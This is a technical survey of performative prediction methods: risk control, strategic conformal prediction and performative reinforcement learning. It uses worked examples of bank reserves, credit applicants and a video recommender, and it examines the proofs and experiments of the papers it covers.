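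A bank that starts with a threshold of 5 sees scores averaging −2.5. Plain recalibration cuts the threshold to −1.22, which puts the reserve below the forecast. Supervisors stop checking, losses rise, and coverage falls from almost 100% to 3% in one round. The cautious start makes the fall worse because it takes the bank further from the conditions its next threshold will cause.

With a guard of 0.2 and unlimited data, the rule in step 3 lowers the threshold by at most 0.5 per round. The threshold falls to 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5, and after nine rounds reaches 0.97, where coverage is 93%. Coverage never drops below 90%. If the reaction turns out to be the harmless kind, the guard slows the decrease unnecessarily. In the original example, the guarded threshold is still 3.64 after four rounds, compared with 2.72 for plain recalibration.

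The guard also needs the cautious start. The algorithm only ever lowers its threshold, so if the first one is unsafe, it stops there and returns it. The first threshold can have some loss, but the safety argument requires its expected loss to be at most α, measured after people have reacted.

### Credit applicants who lower their scores

The experiments in *Performative Risk Control* use the same Kaggle credit records as Perdomo and colleagues. A logistic model predicts each applicant's risk of serious delinquency. The bank automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is at most 1 − q and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The loss is 1 if the bank automatically approves someone who becomes delinquent. Applicants react by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 if this gets them automatically approved, without changing their actual chance of delinquency.

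The researchers set α = 0.3, Δα = 0.082, δ = 0.1 and n = 2,000. A 30% target is stricter than it sounds because they had balanced the sample so that a little under half of the applicants were delinquent. They bounded ε_ℓ at 1.38, the share of delinquent applicants (0.432) times the highest density of those applicants' predicted risks (3.20), and tried guards from 0.001 to 2.

The final loss was in the target range in essentially every run at g = 1 and at g = 2, the only value above the bound of 1.38. The failure rate passed 10% only somewhere between g = 0.5 and g = 0.2. The bound therefore seems to be several times larger than this reaction required, as expected for a bound that has to hold for every pair of thresholds. A larger guard also means more deployments, with runs taking up to 3 rounds at g = 0.2 and up to about 16 at g = 2.

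A further experiment keeps the real proportion of delinquent borrowers, 6.4%, and controls the average of the worst 10% of losses. Each mistaken approval causes a random loss between 0 and 1. Because a tail average reacts more strongly than an ordinary one, the theorem requires a guard ten times as large as ε_ℓ, here 2.05. The sample per round rises to 10,000 because most borrowers have a loss of zero and provide little information. With α = 0.25 and a wide tolerance of 0.12, every run at g = 2 ended inside the range.

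The hard part in practice is choosing g. The researchers suggest using domain knowledge, but a deployer who chooses too small a g would get no warning from the procedure before a threshold fails.

### Sets for the worst response

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* avoids repeated deployment. It assumes that people can change their features from x to Δ(x) but that their outcomes stay the same. For example, a student at risk of dropping out might try to appear less at risk. The user chooses in advance a family of possible responses, which should include no change. For each calibration case, the method computes the largest score that any response in the family could produce. It then sets the threshold at the usual ranked value of these worst-case scores.

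The first theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the outcome under every response in the family at once. The proof is the ordinary conformal argument, which applies because fixing the family before calibration makes the worst-case scores of old and new cases exchangeable.

A second theorem concerns a single calibration sample of n independent cases. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that sample, coverage is at least

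1 − α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 cases, this comes to 86%, and with 10,000 cases to almost 89%.

The responses in the family may depend on the score function but not on the calibrated threshold. To handle reactions to the threshold, the user can include the response to every threshold that the method might choose. The guarantee holds for all of these responses at once, so it holds for the response to the threshold that calibration produces. The user does not have to find the fixed point and needs only data from people who have not yet reacted.

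Guarding against the worst reaction makes intervals wider. In the reserve example, suppose the bank considers reactions to every threshold from 0 to 5 and that a threshold of q adds 0.5q to each loan's score. (This changes outcomes rather than features, but the arithmetic is the same.) The worst reaction adds 2.5, so the threshold is 3.78, which covers 97% of losses. The bank won't publish a threshold above 3.78, so it can drop the reactions to larger ones and calculate again, which gives 3.17. Repeating this produces the high-start sequence in the table without deploying any threshold, but only because the bank knows exactly how officers react.

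#### What happens if the family is wrong

If people respond in a way the family doesn't contain, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between the actual response and the closest one in the family. This bound is nearly useless for deterministic responses, because even a slightly wrong prediction puts the distance at its maximum of 1, as in the example where round incomes all rise by one dollar. The researchers therefore recommend modeling responses as random, so that the predicted and actual responses overlap even when the prediction is somewhat wrong.

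The method also has a version with separate thresholds for groups defined by people's features. The proof for this version has a gap because it uses the threshold of the group a person started in, while the method picks the threshold from the features the person presents. Someone who can move from a group with a threshold of 3 to a group with a threshold of 1 loses the protection. The guarantee still holds if the groups depend only on features that people can't change, such as age.

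#### Experiments and the cost in width

The researchers tested the method on nine datasets with a 90% target. They used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, in a plain version and in a version refitted for ten rounds of repeated risk minimization. They simulated two kinds of response. In one, people weigh the benefit of a change against its cost. In the other, they take up to a fixed number of small random steps and keep the better of two options each time. The table shows some of the results for random steps. Extra size is the average number of additional outcomes in the strategic sets.

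| Dataset | Model | Standard conformal coverage | Strategic coverage | Extra size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | Plain | 49% | 92% | 1.40 |
| Student dropout | Refitted | 75% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Spam email | Plain | 29% | 87% | 0.77 |
| Spam email | Refitted | 46% | 89% | 0.53 |
| Taiwan credit | Plain | 74% | 91% | 0.41 |
| Taiwan credit | Refitted | 78% | 91% | 0.32 |
| Census income | Plain | 36% | 90% | 1.74 |
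| Census income | Refitted | 57% | 89% | 1.03 |

Across all 36 combinations of dataset, model and response, strategic coverage was between 87% and 92%, and standard conformal coverage was between 6% and 78%. The comparison puts the standard method at a disadvantage because a case counts as covered only if the set contains the outcome under every response in the family, while real people make one response each. The theorem also guarantees the strategic method's success here, since the test population responded exactly as assumed in calibration.

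The census results show that most of the method's prediction sets can be uninformative. The outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000, so a set contains at most two outcomes. An average increase of 1.74 means that, under some response in the family, at least 74% of people received a set containing both. Refitting the model before calibration is worthwhile, since it reduced the extra size in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that sets aimed at the stable point are narrower than worst-case sets when feedback is weak, which is plausible, but their experiments don't compare the two.

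A theoretical bound limits the extra width of the prediction set to twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the standard and strategic thresholds. With more calibration data, each threshold converges to a fixed value. If the two values differ at all, the distance approaches 1, and the bound becomes so loose that it allows a set that includes every outcome.

The more informative tests used the wrong family. Coverage held when people took fewer steps than the calibration allowed for, but generally failed when they took more, unless the calibration already allowed for so many steps that further ones made little difference. When random noise was added to the responses, coverage nearly held for small changes and failed for large ones. The refitted model was less robust to this noise than the plain one, although its coverage had been steadier when only the number of steps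 varied.

### What the bank must know

The reserve example puts all of these methods on one scale. The last two columns give the threshold and the share of losses it covers after loan officers have reacted.

| Method | What the bank must know about the reaction | Deployments before this threshold | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | Nothing | None | 1.28 | 74% |
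| Plain recalibration from 5 | Losses rise with the threshold | Four | 2.72 | 91% |
| *Performative Risk Control* from 5, g = 0.2 | A limit on the change in the miss rate per unit of threshold | Four | 3.64 | 97% |
| *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, thresholds 0 to 5 | Every reaction that might occur | None | 3.78 | 97% |
| Exact fixed point | The whole reaction | None | 2.56 | 90% |

The transfer theorem instead requires knowing how far the deployed model is from the stable one, and it assumes that the published sets don't change the data.

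A bank can check some of these assumptions. After each deployment in *Performative Risk Control*, it can compare the new threshold's average loss on the old data with its average loss on the new data. Dividing the difference by the size of the step gives an estimate of the local reaction, and if that estimate is close to g, the bank should raise g before it lowers the threshold again. The bank can't learn from this estimate how people would react to thresholds it hasn't tried. For *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, the bank can compare the features people present after deployment with those its family predicted. By then, the first applicants have already received sets that might be too narrow.

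## A reinforcement-learning policy that changes its environment

People who react to the policy of a recommender system or a self-driving car can change both the reward for an action and the state that follows it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended the theory of retraining to such policies. Deploying a policy π produces a Markov decision process M(π) with its own transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π, while the states, actions, starting distribution and discount factor γ stay the same. The framework assumes that the environment finishes reacting before the learner collects data, which excludes environments that adapt slowly.

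Let V(π; π′) be the expected return of policy π in the environment that π′ produces. As with models, a *performatively stable policy* π_S maximizes V(π; π_S) over π, and a *performatively optimal policy* maximizes V(π; π).

Mandal and colleagues show that a stable policy can be suboptimal, using an example with one state and two actions. If the policy plays action *a* with probability θ, *a* earns ½ − εθ and *b* earns ½ + εθ. Always playing *b* is stable and earns ½ per step. Playing *a* with probability ¼ raises the reward of *b*, and the policy then earns an average of ½ + ε/8 per step.

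### Why plain repeated optimization jumps

Suppose a recommender shows videos from category A with probability θ and from category B otherwise, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users tire of what they see often, so they click on A with probability 0.9 − 0.5θ and on B with probability 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the recommender shows only A, users click on it 40% of the time and would click on B 80% of the time, so retraining switches entirely to B. Users then click on B 30% of the time and would click on A 90% of the time, so retraining switches back. The policy alternates forever between θ = 1 and θ = 0, although θ = 0.6 is stable and gets clicks 60% of the time.

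The jumps come from the shape of the optimization problem. Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s during an episode. These frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), and dividing each by the total for its state gives back the policy. The expected return is the sum of d(s, a)r(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in d. A set of frequencies is possible only if visits to every state balance:

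Σₐ d(s, a) = (probability of starting in s) + γ Σ over s′, a of d(s′, a) P(s | s′, a).

These equations, together with d ≥ 0, define a region with flat sides. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner of this region, and at a corner the policy takes one fixed action in each state it visits. A small change in the rewards can make a different corner optimal.

A stable occupancy measure nevertheless exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with d. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows the best response to be a convex set of equally good solutions. But repeated optimization may not stay at the stable point. At θ = 0.6, both categories get clicks 60% of the time, so every policy is a best response, and a solver may return θ = 1.

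### Regularizing the visit frequencies

Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a quadratic penalty. In each round the learner deploys the policy for d_t, observes the resulting rewards r_t and transitions P_t, and chooses the d that maximizes

Σ d(s, a) r_t(s, a) − (λ/2)‖d‖²

among the frequencies possible under P_t. Here λ is the strength of the regularization. The penalty favours spreading visits over many states and actions. It also makes the best response unique.

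The sensitivity condition, with two constants, is that for any two occupancy measures d and d′,

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p‖d − d′‖.

If only the rewards react, any λ above ε_r guarantees convergence to a unique stable point. Completing the square shows that the regularized best response is the possible measure d closest to r_t/λ. The possible measures form a fixed convex set, and moving two points to their closest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. Two deployed measures d and d′ therefore lead to best responses at most ρ‖d − d′‖ apart, where the contraction factor ρ = ε_r/λ is below 1 when λ > ε_r.

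For the recommender with γ = 0.9, ε_r is 0.05, and retraining replaces θ with ½ + (0.6 − θ)/(20λ), kept between 0 and 1. The table's last column gives the extra clicks per step the recommender would get if it showed only the better category and users did not react.

| λ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Stable θ | Clicks forgone per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0 |
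| 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.563 | 0.533 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.480 | 0.506 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.047 |

Stronger regularization settles the policy faster but pulls it towards an even split.

### When the transitions react too

If the transitions react, the set of possible frequencies changes in every round, and the short proof no longer applies. Mandal and colleagues turn to the dual problem, which assigns a price h(s) to each state and has no constraints that move. Their proof has three steps:

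1. With S states and A actions, the dual objective has curvature of at least A(1 − γ)²/λ.
2. When the deployed measure changes from d to d′, the slope of the dual objective changes by at most a constant times ‖d − d′‖. As in the proof of Perdomo and colleagues, the curvature then limits how far the optimal prices can move.
3. The frequencies follow from the prices, d(s, a) = [r(s, a) − h(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)h(s′)]/λ, so a small change in prices gives a small change in frequencies.

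The resulting theorem states that repeated optimization converges whenever

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

The contraction factor ρ is the right-hand side divided by λ. The policy is within δ of the stable one after 2 ln(2/(δ(1 − γ)))/(1 − ρ) rounds.

When transitions react to the policy, a large enough λ cannot always compensate for the reaction, contrary to this theorem. In one counterexample, an episode starts in one state and moves to room Y or room Z, where it stays. Every action earns the same reward, and γ = 0.9. If the policy plays action 1 with probability u, action 1 leads to Y with probability 0.4 + 0.4u and action 2 leads there with probability 0.2 + 0.4u.

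Since all rewards are equal, the learner minimizes only the penalty, so its choice is the same for every positive λ. The penalty favours dividing time evenly between the rooms. If the policy always plays action 1, that action leads to Y 80% of the time and action 2 would lead there 60% of the time, so the learner switches to action 2. Action 2 then leads to Y only 20% of the time, and action 1 would lead there 40% of the time, so the learner switches back. The policy alternates forever, although an even split between the actions is stable. The sensitivity ε_p is at most 0.57, so the theorem guarantees convergence for λ above about 5.3 million.

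The second step of the proof wrongly bounds the size of the dual variables by 3S/(1 − γ)², regardless of λ. The frequencies must add up to 1/(1 − γ), so by the formula in the third step the dual variables must grow in proportion to λ. This growth cancels the benefit of a larger λ for the part of the reaction that comes from transitions. A correct theorem needs a separate limit on ε_p, which later theorems include.

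### What regularization costs in reward

A stable policy for the regularized objective is only approximately stable for the original one. In the environment it induces, its expected return is at most λ/(2(1 − γ)²) below the best possible, because the penalty on any occupancy measure is at most that large. For the recommender at λ = 0.1, this bound is 5, while the actual shortfall is 0.31 and the expected return is about 6.

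For the recommender, the theorem requires a λ of 12,000, although any value above 0.05 is enough. It then guarantees a shortfall of at most 600,000, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 10. The general bound has a factor of (1 − γ)⁶ in its denominator, so it is informative only for extremely weak reactions or short horizons.

Mandal and colleagues also compare the regularized stable policy with the performatively optimal one. A smaller λ reduces the reward lost directly to the penalty but lets the two policies be further apart. When λ balances these effects, the shortfall shrinks like ε^(2/3) for small ε, where ε is the larger of ε_r and ε_p. The proof relies on the same bound on the prices, so the exact rate is uncertain when transitions react.

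### Gradient steps and finite trajectories

Solving the whole optimization problem in every round can be expensive. The second algorithm takes one gradient step of size η and then moves to the closest set of frequencies possible under the current transitions:

d_{t+1} = the possible d closest to (1 − ηλ)d_t + ηr_t.

The convergence theorem for this version sets η = 1/λ, so the old measure d_t drops out of the update and the learner moves to the feasible point closest to r_t/λ, which is the full regularized optimum. The theorem is therefore a second result about repeated optimization. It does limit ε_p separately from λ, and with ten states and γ = 0.9, ε_p must be below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

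In a real deployment, the learner sees only the steps that its own policy generated, not P_t and r_t. If the recommender shows only B, its data contain no clicks on A, so the learner can't tell whether users would now prefer A, however much data it collects. Mandal and colleagues assume that the best response visits each state–action pair at most a fixed factor more often than the deployed policy does. This condition is standard in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from records that another policy produced. Regularization helps because it keeps the recommender showing both categories.

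The finite-sample algorithm solves a max–min problem over frequencies and Lagrange multipliers. It weights each recorded step by its frequency under the candidate solution divided by its frequency when the learner collected the data. The theorem doubles the required λ and requires a number of steps per round that grows like A²B²/δ⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Halving δ, the final distance from the stable policy, therefore takes about sixteen times as much data in every round. The theorem also assumes that steps are drawn independently from the policy's visit frequencies, but successive steps of a real episode depend on each other.

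### A grid world with followers

The experiments use a grid in which one actor moves from a starting cell to a goal. A learner chooses the direction of each move, and several followers vote on whether to override it. If most followers intervene, the actor moves in the direction they choose. The penalty per visit is 0.01 for ordinary cells, 0.02 for some others and 0.5 for dangerous ones. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and a follower who intervenes receives a penalty of 0.05.

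The followers are the environment that reacts to the learner. Each has its own faulty map of the grid, in which cells change type at random with probability 0.3, so some interventions are unnecessary or harmful. After each deployment, the simulation computes how valuable every intervention looks to each follower, given the learner's policy, and averages these values over the followers. It then chooses interventions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × average value). The parameter β sets how sharply the followers respond to these values and is unrelated to the smoothness of a loss. At β = 0 they ignore the values, and at a very large β they almost always choose the intervention with the highest average value.

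The researchers ran 1,000 rounds with γ = 0.9 and measured how far the learner's visit frequencies moved from one round to the next.

| Varied | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of the response, β | λ = 1 | Failed to converge at β = 200, converged for smoother responses |
| Regularization, λ | β = 10 | Converged only for large enough λ, and faster as λ grew |
| Gradient step size, η | – | Converged for small steps, fastest near 1/λ, and diverged for large steps |
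| Trajectories per round | – | Settled in a smaller neighbourhood of the stable policy with more data |

In the finite-data runs, the learner observed trajectories of up to 100 steps, and the researchers repeated each run with 20 random seeds. They compared the max–min method with a simpler one that estimates the rewards and transitions and then solves the regularized problem as if the estimates were exact. With 500 or 1,000 trajectories per round, the max–min method ended closer to the stable policy than the simpler one did.

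The experiments do not test the theorem's threshold. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the theorem applies only if 2ε_r + 5Sε_p is below 1/(120,000 S^(3/2)), and the paper reports no sensitivities for the grid. Convergence at λ = 1 probably means that the sufficient conditions are stricter than necessary. The experiments measure whether the policy stops changing, but not how much the regularization reduces reward.

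Real followers may react more abruptly than a smooth formula allows. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) notes that the sensitivity conditions are hard to verify and can fail when other agents switch to their best responses. The paper studies mixtures of policies for such cases.

### Larger state spaces

Most practical problems have too many states and actions for a table with one entry per pair. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) instead describes each state–action pair by a vector φ(s, a) of k known features. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features, with coefficients that depend on the deployed policy. The penalty applies to the expected features Φᵀd rather than to d, where the matrix Φ contains all the feature vectors.

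Let ε_θ and ε_μ be the sensitivities of the reward and transition coefficients. This theorem requires the regularization λ to exceed a multiple of ε_θ + αγ√k ε_μ, where α grows like 1/(1 − γ). Unlike the first theorem, it also requires ε_μ to be below a threshold that does not depend on λ. In the tabular case, the required λ is smaller than in the 2023 theorem by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³.

With finite data, the number of samples the learner needs per round grows like k⁵/((1 − γ)²δ⁴), which does not depend directly on the number of states. In the tabular case, where k = SA, the bound grows like S⁵A⁵, compared with S⁶A² in the earlier paper, so it scales better with the number of states and worse with the number of actions.

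However, the method also assumes that, for some κ > 0, the expected features of any two valid occupancy measures differ by at least √κ times as much as the measures do. This limits the gain because the features must distinguish all valid measures. If the environment does not react and the policy can reach every state, these measures fill a region with S(A − 1) dimensions, so the method needs k ≥ S(A − 1) features. With two actions, that is at least as many features as states. Mandal and Radanović explain that without the assumption about features, retraining could end at another measure with the same expected features as the stable one. A guarantee for small k would probably have to concern the expected features, but the recommendations depend on the whole measure.

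They apply the framework to games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with the same exponential rule as in the grid world. Their bound on how much the leader's rewards can change includes β as a factor, which is consistent with the failure to converge at β = 200.

### Searching for the optimal policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, search for the performatively optimal policy by comparing deployments. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

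1. Choose random directions in which to change the action probabilities. For each direction, deploy one policy slightly to one side of the current policy and one slightly to the other side.
2. Estimate the value of each of these policies in the environment it produces. The differences give an estimate of the gradient of V(π; π).
3. Move part of the way towards the policy that this gradient favours most, while keeping the probability of every action above a fixed minimum.

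For the recommender without regularization, the stable policy shows A 60% of the time and earns 0.6 clicks per step. Deploying θ = 0.59 earns 0.6009 and θ = 0.61 earns 0.5989, so the algorithm would lower θ towards the optimum at 0.55, which earns 0.6025. Moving to the optimum gains only 0.0025 clicks per step, and the algorithm has to learn from differences of about 0.001.

The theorem concerns an objective with an entropy bonus, which rewards random action choices. The rewards and transitions must be differentiable in the policy, with limits on how fast they and their slopes change as the policy changes. Every policy must visit every state with some minimum discounted frequency v. The entropy bonus must also be strong enough to outweigh the environment's reaction to the policy. Under these conditions, any policy at which the value can't increase to first order is optimal.

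As in the corrected picture of retraining, increasing λ is not enough. The guarantee also requires the transition sensitivity, measured per unit change in the policy, to be below about v²(1 − γ)²/(6γS√A ln A). With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, v can be at most 0.1, since the ten visit frequencies add up to 1. The limit is then below one millionth, even if every policy visits all states equally often. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm can work when it isn't met. In the one reported simulation, the algorithm reached a higher value than repeated retraining, both with and without the entropy bonus.

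The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor, to get within ε of the optimal value. Each evaluation requires deploying a new policy and waiting for the environment to react. This may be acceptable for a simulated game, but testing thousands of policies for a fleet of cars on public roads would be hard to justify.

### Return intervals at a stable policy

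An operator who has reached a stable policy can use the ordinary conformal argument to construct an interval for the return. Retraining produces the same policy if the best response is unique, which regularization guarantees. All episodes then come from one distribution, and if they are independent, their returns are exchangeable.

The operator can take the interval from the 5th smallest to the 95th smallest return of 99 episodes under π_S. If there are no ties, this interval contains the next episode's return with probability exactly 90%. It may be wide because it has to account for the randomness of a whole episode.

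A frozen policy gives the same coverage whether or not it is stable, as a frozen credit model does. Stability lets the operator keep retraining without invalidating the interval, because retraining an exactly stable policy returns the same policy. When the recommender instead alternates between showing only A and only B, the expected return alternates between 4 and 3, and each interval describes the policy that retraining has just replaced.

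This requires the operator to use the same regularization in every round. Without the penalty, the recommender that had settled at θ = 0.533 would switch to showing only A, because A gets clicked more often than B. Publishing the interval must also not change behaviour.

With finite data, each retraining gives a slightly different policy. Suppose the recommender uses λ = 0.1 and sees 1,000 recommendations per round. Near the stable policy, its estimate of the difference between the two click rates has a standard error of about 0.031, and half of any error in this estimate is added to the next θ. Half of θ's previous deviation from its stable value also carries over, with the opposite sign. θ therefore keeps fluctuating around 0.533 with a standard deviation of about 0.018. A hundred times more data per round would reduce this to 0.0018. At any finite sample size, the returns used for calibration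 come from a slightly different policy than the one used in the next episode.

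## Return intervals while the policy is still being updated

Operators want return intervals before the learner has found a stable policy. Suppose an operator calibrates a 90% interval on episodes of the current policy π, and the learner then updates π to π′. The coverage guarantee is for a new episode of π, but the next user gets an episode of π′.

### Different actions and a different environment

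Two things change with the policy. The new policy chooses different actions, and the environment responds to it with different transitions and rewards. Let P_π and R_π be the transition probabilities and reward distribution in the environment that π produces. The probability of an episode under π is the probability of its starting state times the product, over its steps, of

π(a | s) · R_π(r | s, a) · P_π(s′ | s, a).

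The starting distribution does not depend on the policy, so an episode is more or less likely under π′ by a factor of

∏ π′(a | s)/π(a | s) × ∏ [R_π′(r | s, a) P_π′(s′ | s, a)]/[R_π(r | s, a) P_π(s′ | s, a)].

The operator knows both policies, so it can calculate the first product from a recorded episode. The second product describes the environment's response, and the operator has no data on it until someone deploys π′.

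The second product can matter a lot. In the recommender from the previous section, with λ = 0.1, one round of retraining raises the probability θ of showing category A from 0.3 to 0.65.

| Policy | Environment | Click rate on A | Click rate on B | Clicks per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 75% | 45% | 0.540 |
| New | Old | 75% | 45% | 0.645 |
| New | New | 57.5% | 62.5% | 0.593 |

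To correct for the new actions, the operator can weight each recorded recommendation of A by 0.65/0.3 = 2.17 and each recommendation of B by 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. This moves the estimate from the first row to the second. But users tire of A, which cancels half of the gain, so the weighted estimate is too high by the same amount that the unweighted one was too low.

For episodes of 100 recommendations, the old policy's undiscounted returns give an interval of 46 to 62 clicks. Using exact action weights changes the interval to 57 to 72. Under the new policy, the first interval covers about 74% of episodes and the second about 71%, so correcting for the actions alone makes coverage slightly worse.

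Some reactions belong to the first part of the change. A pedestrian who stops because a car is close follows a rule that the transition probabilities already contain. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which some agents switch policy and the others keep theirs. The others still act differently because they encounter different states, but the ratio of action probabilities includes only the agents that switched. In the paper's simulations, standard conformal regions that ignored the switch lost up to 20% coverage. If pedestrians instead learn over many trips that this car always brakes, their rule changes, and the ratio is no longer enough.

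### Weights from action probabilities

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) uses this ratio to build an interval for the return of a policy that nobody has run. It assumes that transitions and rewards are the same under that policy and the one that produced the data. The method weights each recorded episode by how much more likely its return is under the new policy, and sets the threshold at a weighted quantile of the scores. It also weights the unseen episode, whose score it treats as infinite. If that weight is more than a share α of the total, the interval is infinite. With exact weights, coverage is at least 1 − α.

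If the operator has to estimate the weights, coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error in them. The same bound applies when the environment responds and the operator uses action weights anyway. In that case, half the average absolute error is the total variation distance between the distributions of the new policy's returns in the old and new environments. For the recommender's 100-step episodes, that distance is about 0.41, so the guarantee drops from 90% to 49%, though actual coverage is 71%.

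Long episodes are a problem even in a fixed environment, because the ratios multiply. A simulation in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has two states. The new policy stays in the second with probability 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the old policy, so each step there multiplies the weight by 1.5. The weight is 7.6 after 5 such steps and about 190,000 after 30, so a few episodes can determine the whole interval.

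Gan and colleagues therefore add up the rewards from only k recorded steps and draw the rest of the return from a learned model, so each weight contains only k action ratios. In large samples, coverage falls by at most the error in the weights plus √(2cγᵏW), where c is the highest density of the returns and W is the error of the learned return distribution in Wasserstein distance. With c = 0.4, γ = 0.8 and W = 0.1, the second term is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.16 for k = 5, so the guarantee is weak. In their simulations, coverage was still close to the 90% target for every k from 1 to 5, and the intervals were wider for larger k. The method assumes fixed transition probabilities. If the environment responded to the new policy, the recorded rewards and the learned model would both describe the environment before the update.

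Action weights also require that the old policy sometimes took the actions the new one takes, which is usually not true of deterministic controllers. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the physics never changes. A controller must keep a quantity x at or above zero. Its model predicts that an input u changes x at rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u.

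The calibration policy always applies the same negative input, so x rises and every calibration episode is safe. Conformal prediction then gives a bound r on the model's error that is valid for that policy. When x reaches zero, a new controller that uses r as its safety margin must apply an input of at least r, which its model predicts will push x upwards. The input actually pushes x below zero. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues respond by enlarging the margin at each update to allow for the largest possible growth in the error.

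### When the learner updates on its own data

Foffano and colleagues also assume that the new policy does not depend on the calibration episodes. A learner that updates on those episodes breaks this assumption. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends conformal prediction to data from such a learner.

With exchangeable data, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the new case. In general, if the data have joint density f and only the unordered set of values is known, the probability that zᵢ is the new case is

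wᵢ = (sum of f over all orderings that put zᵢ last)/(sum of f over all orderings).

Prinster and colleagues prove that a conformal set with these weights has coverage of at least 1 − α, whatever the joint density f of the data. To calculate the set, the operator must know f and sum (n + 1)! terms.

Both tasks become easier if the agent chooses each input X using past data and the distribution of the outcome Y given X never changes. The outcome probabilities then appear in every ordering and cancel, leaving only the probability that the agent would have chosen each input if it had seen the data in that order. The operator must therefore know the agent's choice probabilities for data sets the agent never had, which can mean refitting the model on each one.

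With 32 initial cases and five later choices, the exact calculation has about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues approximate it by keeping only the factors for the last few choices. Keeping the factors for the last two reduces the number of terms to 1,332, but the approximate weights no longer provide the exact coverage guarantee.

The approximation was tested on simulated protein design, where a model repeatedly picks the next protein to measure. Over five rounds, the two-factor version kept coverage above the target, while coverage from a method that corrected for only one round of choices fell below the target in rounds two to four. With a neural network and three or four factors, coverage held for ten rounds, but some intervals were infinitely wide.

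An environment that responds to the policy violates the condition that Y given X stays the same. The general theorem still applies, but the operator would have to know how the environment responds. Suppose a recommender's operator knew that showing A more often by one percentage point lowers the click rate on A by half a point. The operator could then multiply the action weight for a click on A, 2.17, by the response ratio 0.575/0.75 to get the correct weight of 1.66. However, this effect is difficult to learn before deploying the new policy.

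Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead use the weights to decide how far a policy may move. Starting from a safe policy π₀ and an optimized policy π′, they define

π^(β)(a | x) ∝ min(π′(a | x), β·π₀(a | x)).

A small β gives nearly the safe policy, and a large β gives the optimized one. The method raises β from its lowest value and stops before a weighted sum exceeds α. This sum is the weighted average loss on the safe policy's data plus a worst-case allowance for the next case. The expected loss of the resulting policy is at most α + max(α, B − α)·ε, where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the choice of β can depend on any single case. In a simulated sequence-design task, over 80% of proposals soon became infeasible without this limit, and the method kept that share under control.

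The limit on β also keeps the weights from growing too large. If the loss is 1 when a return falls below a chosen floor and 0 otherwise, the method could in principle limit the probability of such a return, although the experiments do not test this. The argument assumes that the old and new data differ only in how the agent distributes its actions, which, as noted in the paper, requires a stationary environment. If the environment does respond to the policy, a small β may keep that response small, but the method cannot measure it.

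### A bound that grows with the length of the episode

An operator without usable weights can still bound the loss of coverage if it knows how much each part of the system can change. The bound below combines a coupling argument and a union bound, both standard, and is not a published theorem about performative environments.

Let δ_a be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action probabilities of π and π′. Let δ_p and δ_r be the corresponding distances for the next state and the reward, over all states and actions. If episodes last H steps, the old interval covers the return of the next episode of π′ with probability at least

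1 − α − H(δ_a + δ_p + δ_r).

The proof compares an episode of π in its environment with an episode of π′ in its own.

1. Start both episodes in the same state. If two distributions are a total variation distance δ apart, it is always possible to link a draw from one to a draw from the other so that they differ with probability only δ.
2. Link the two actions in this way. They differ with probability at most δ_a. If they match, link the rewards and next states in the same way, assuming that the two are independent given the state and action.
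3. The probability that the episodes first differ at any given step is therefore at most δ_a + δ_p + δ_r, and the probability that they differ anywhere is at most H times that.
4. If the episodes never differ, they have the same return, and the interval contains both returns or neither. The two coverage probabilities are therefore at most H(δ_a + δ_p + δ_r) apart.

The argument works for each possible set of calibration episodes, so it holds even if the learner used those episodes to choose π′, as long as the three distances are valid limits for every update the learner might make.

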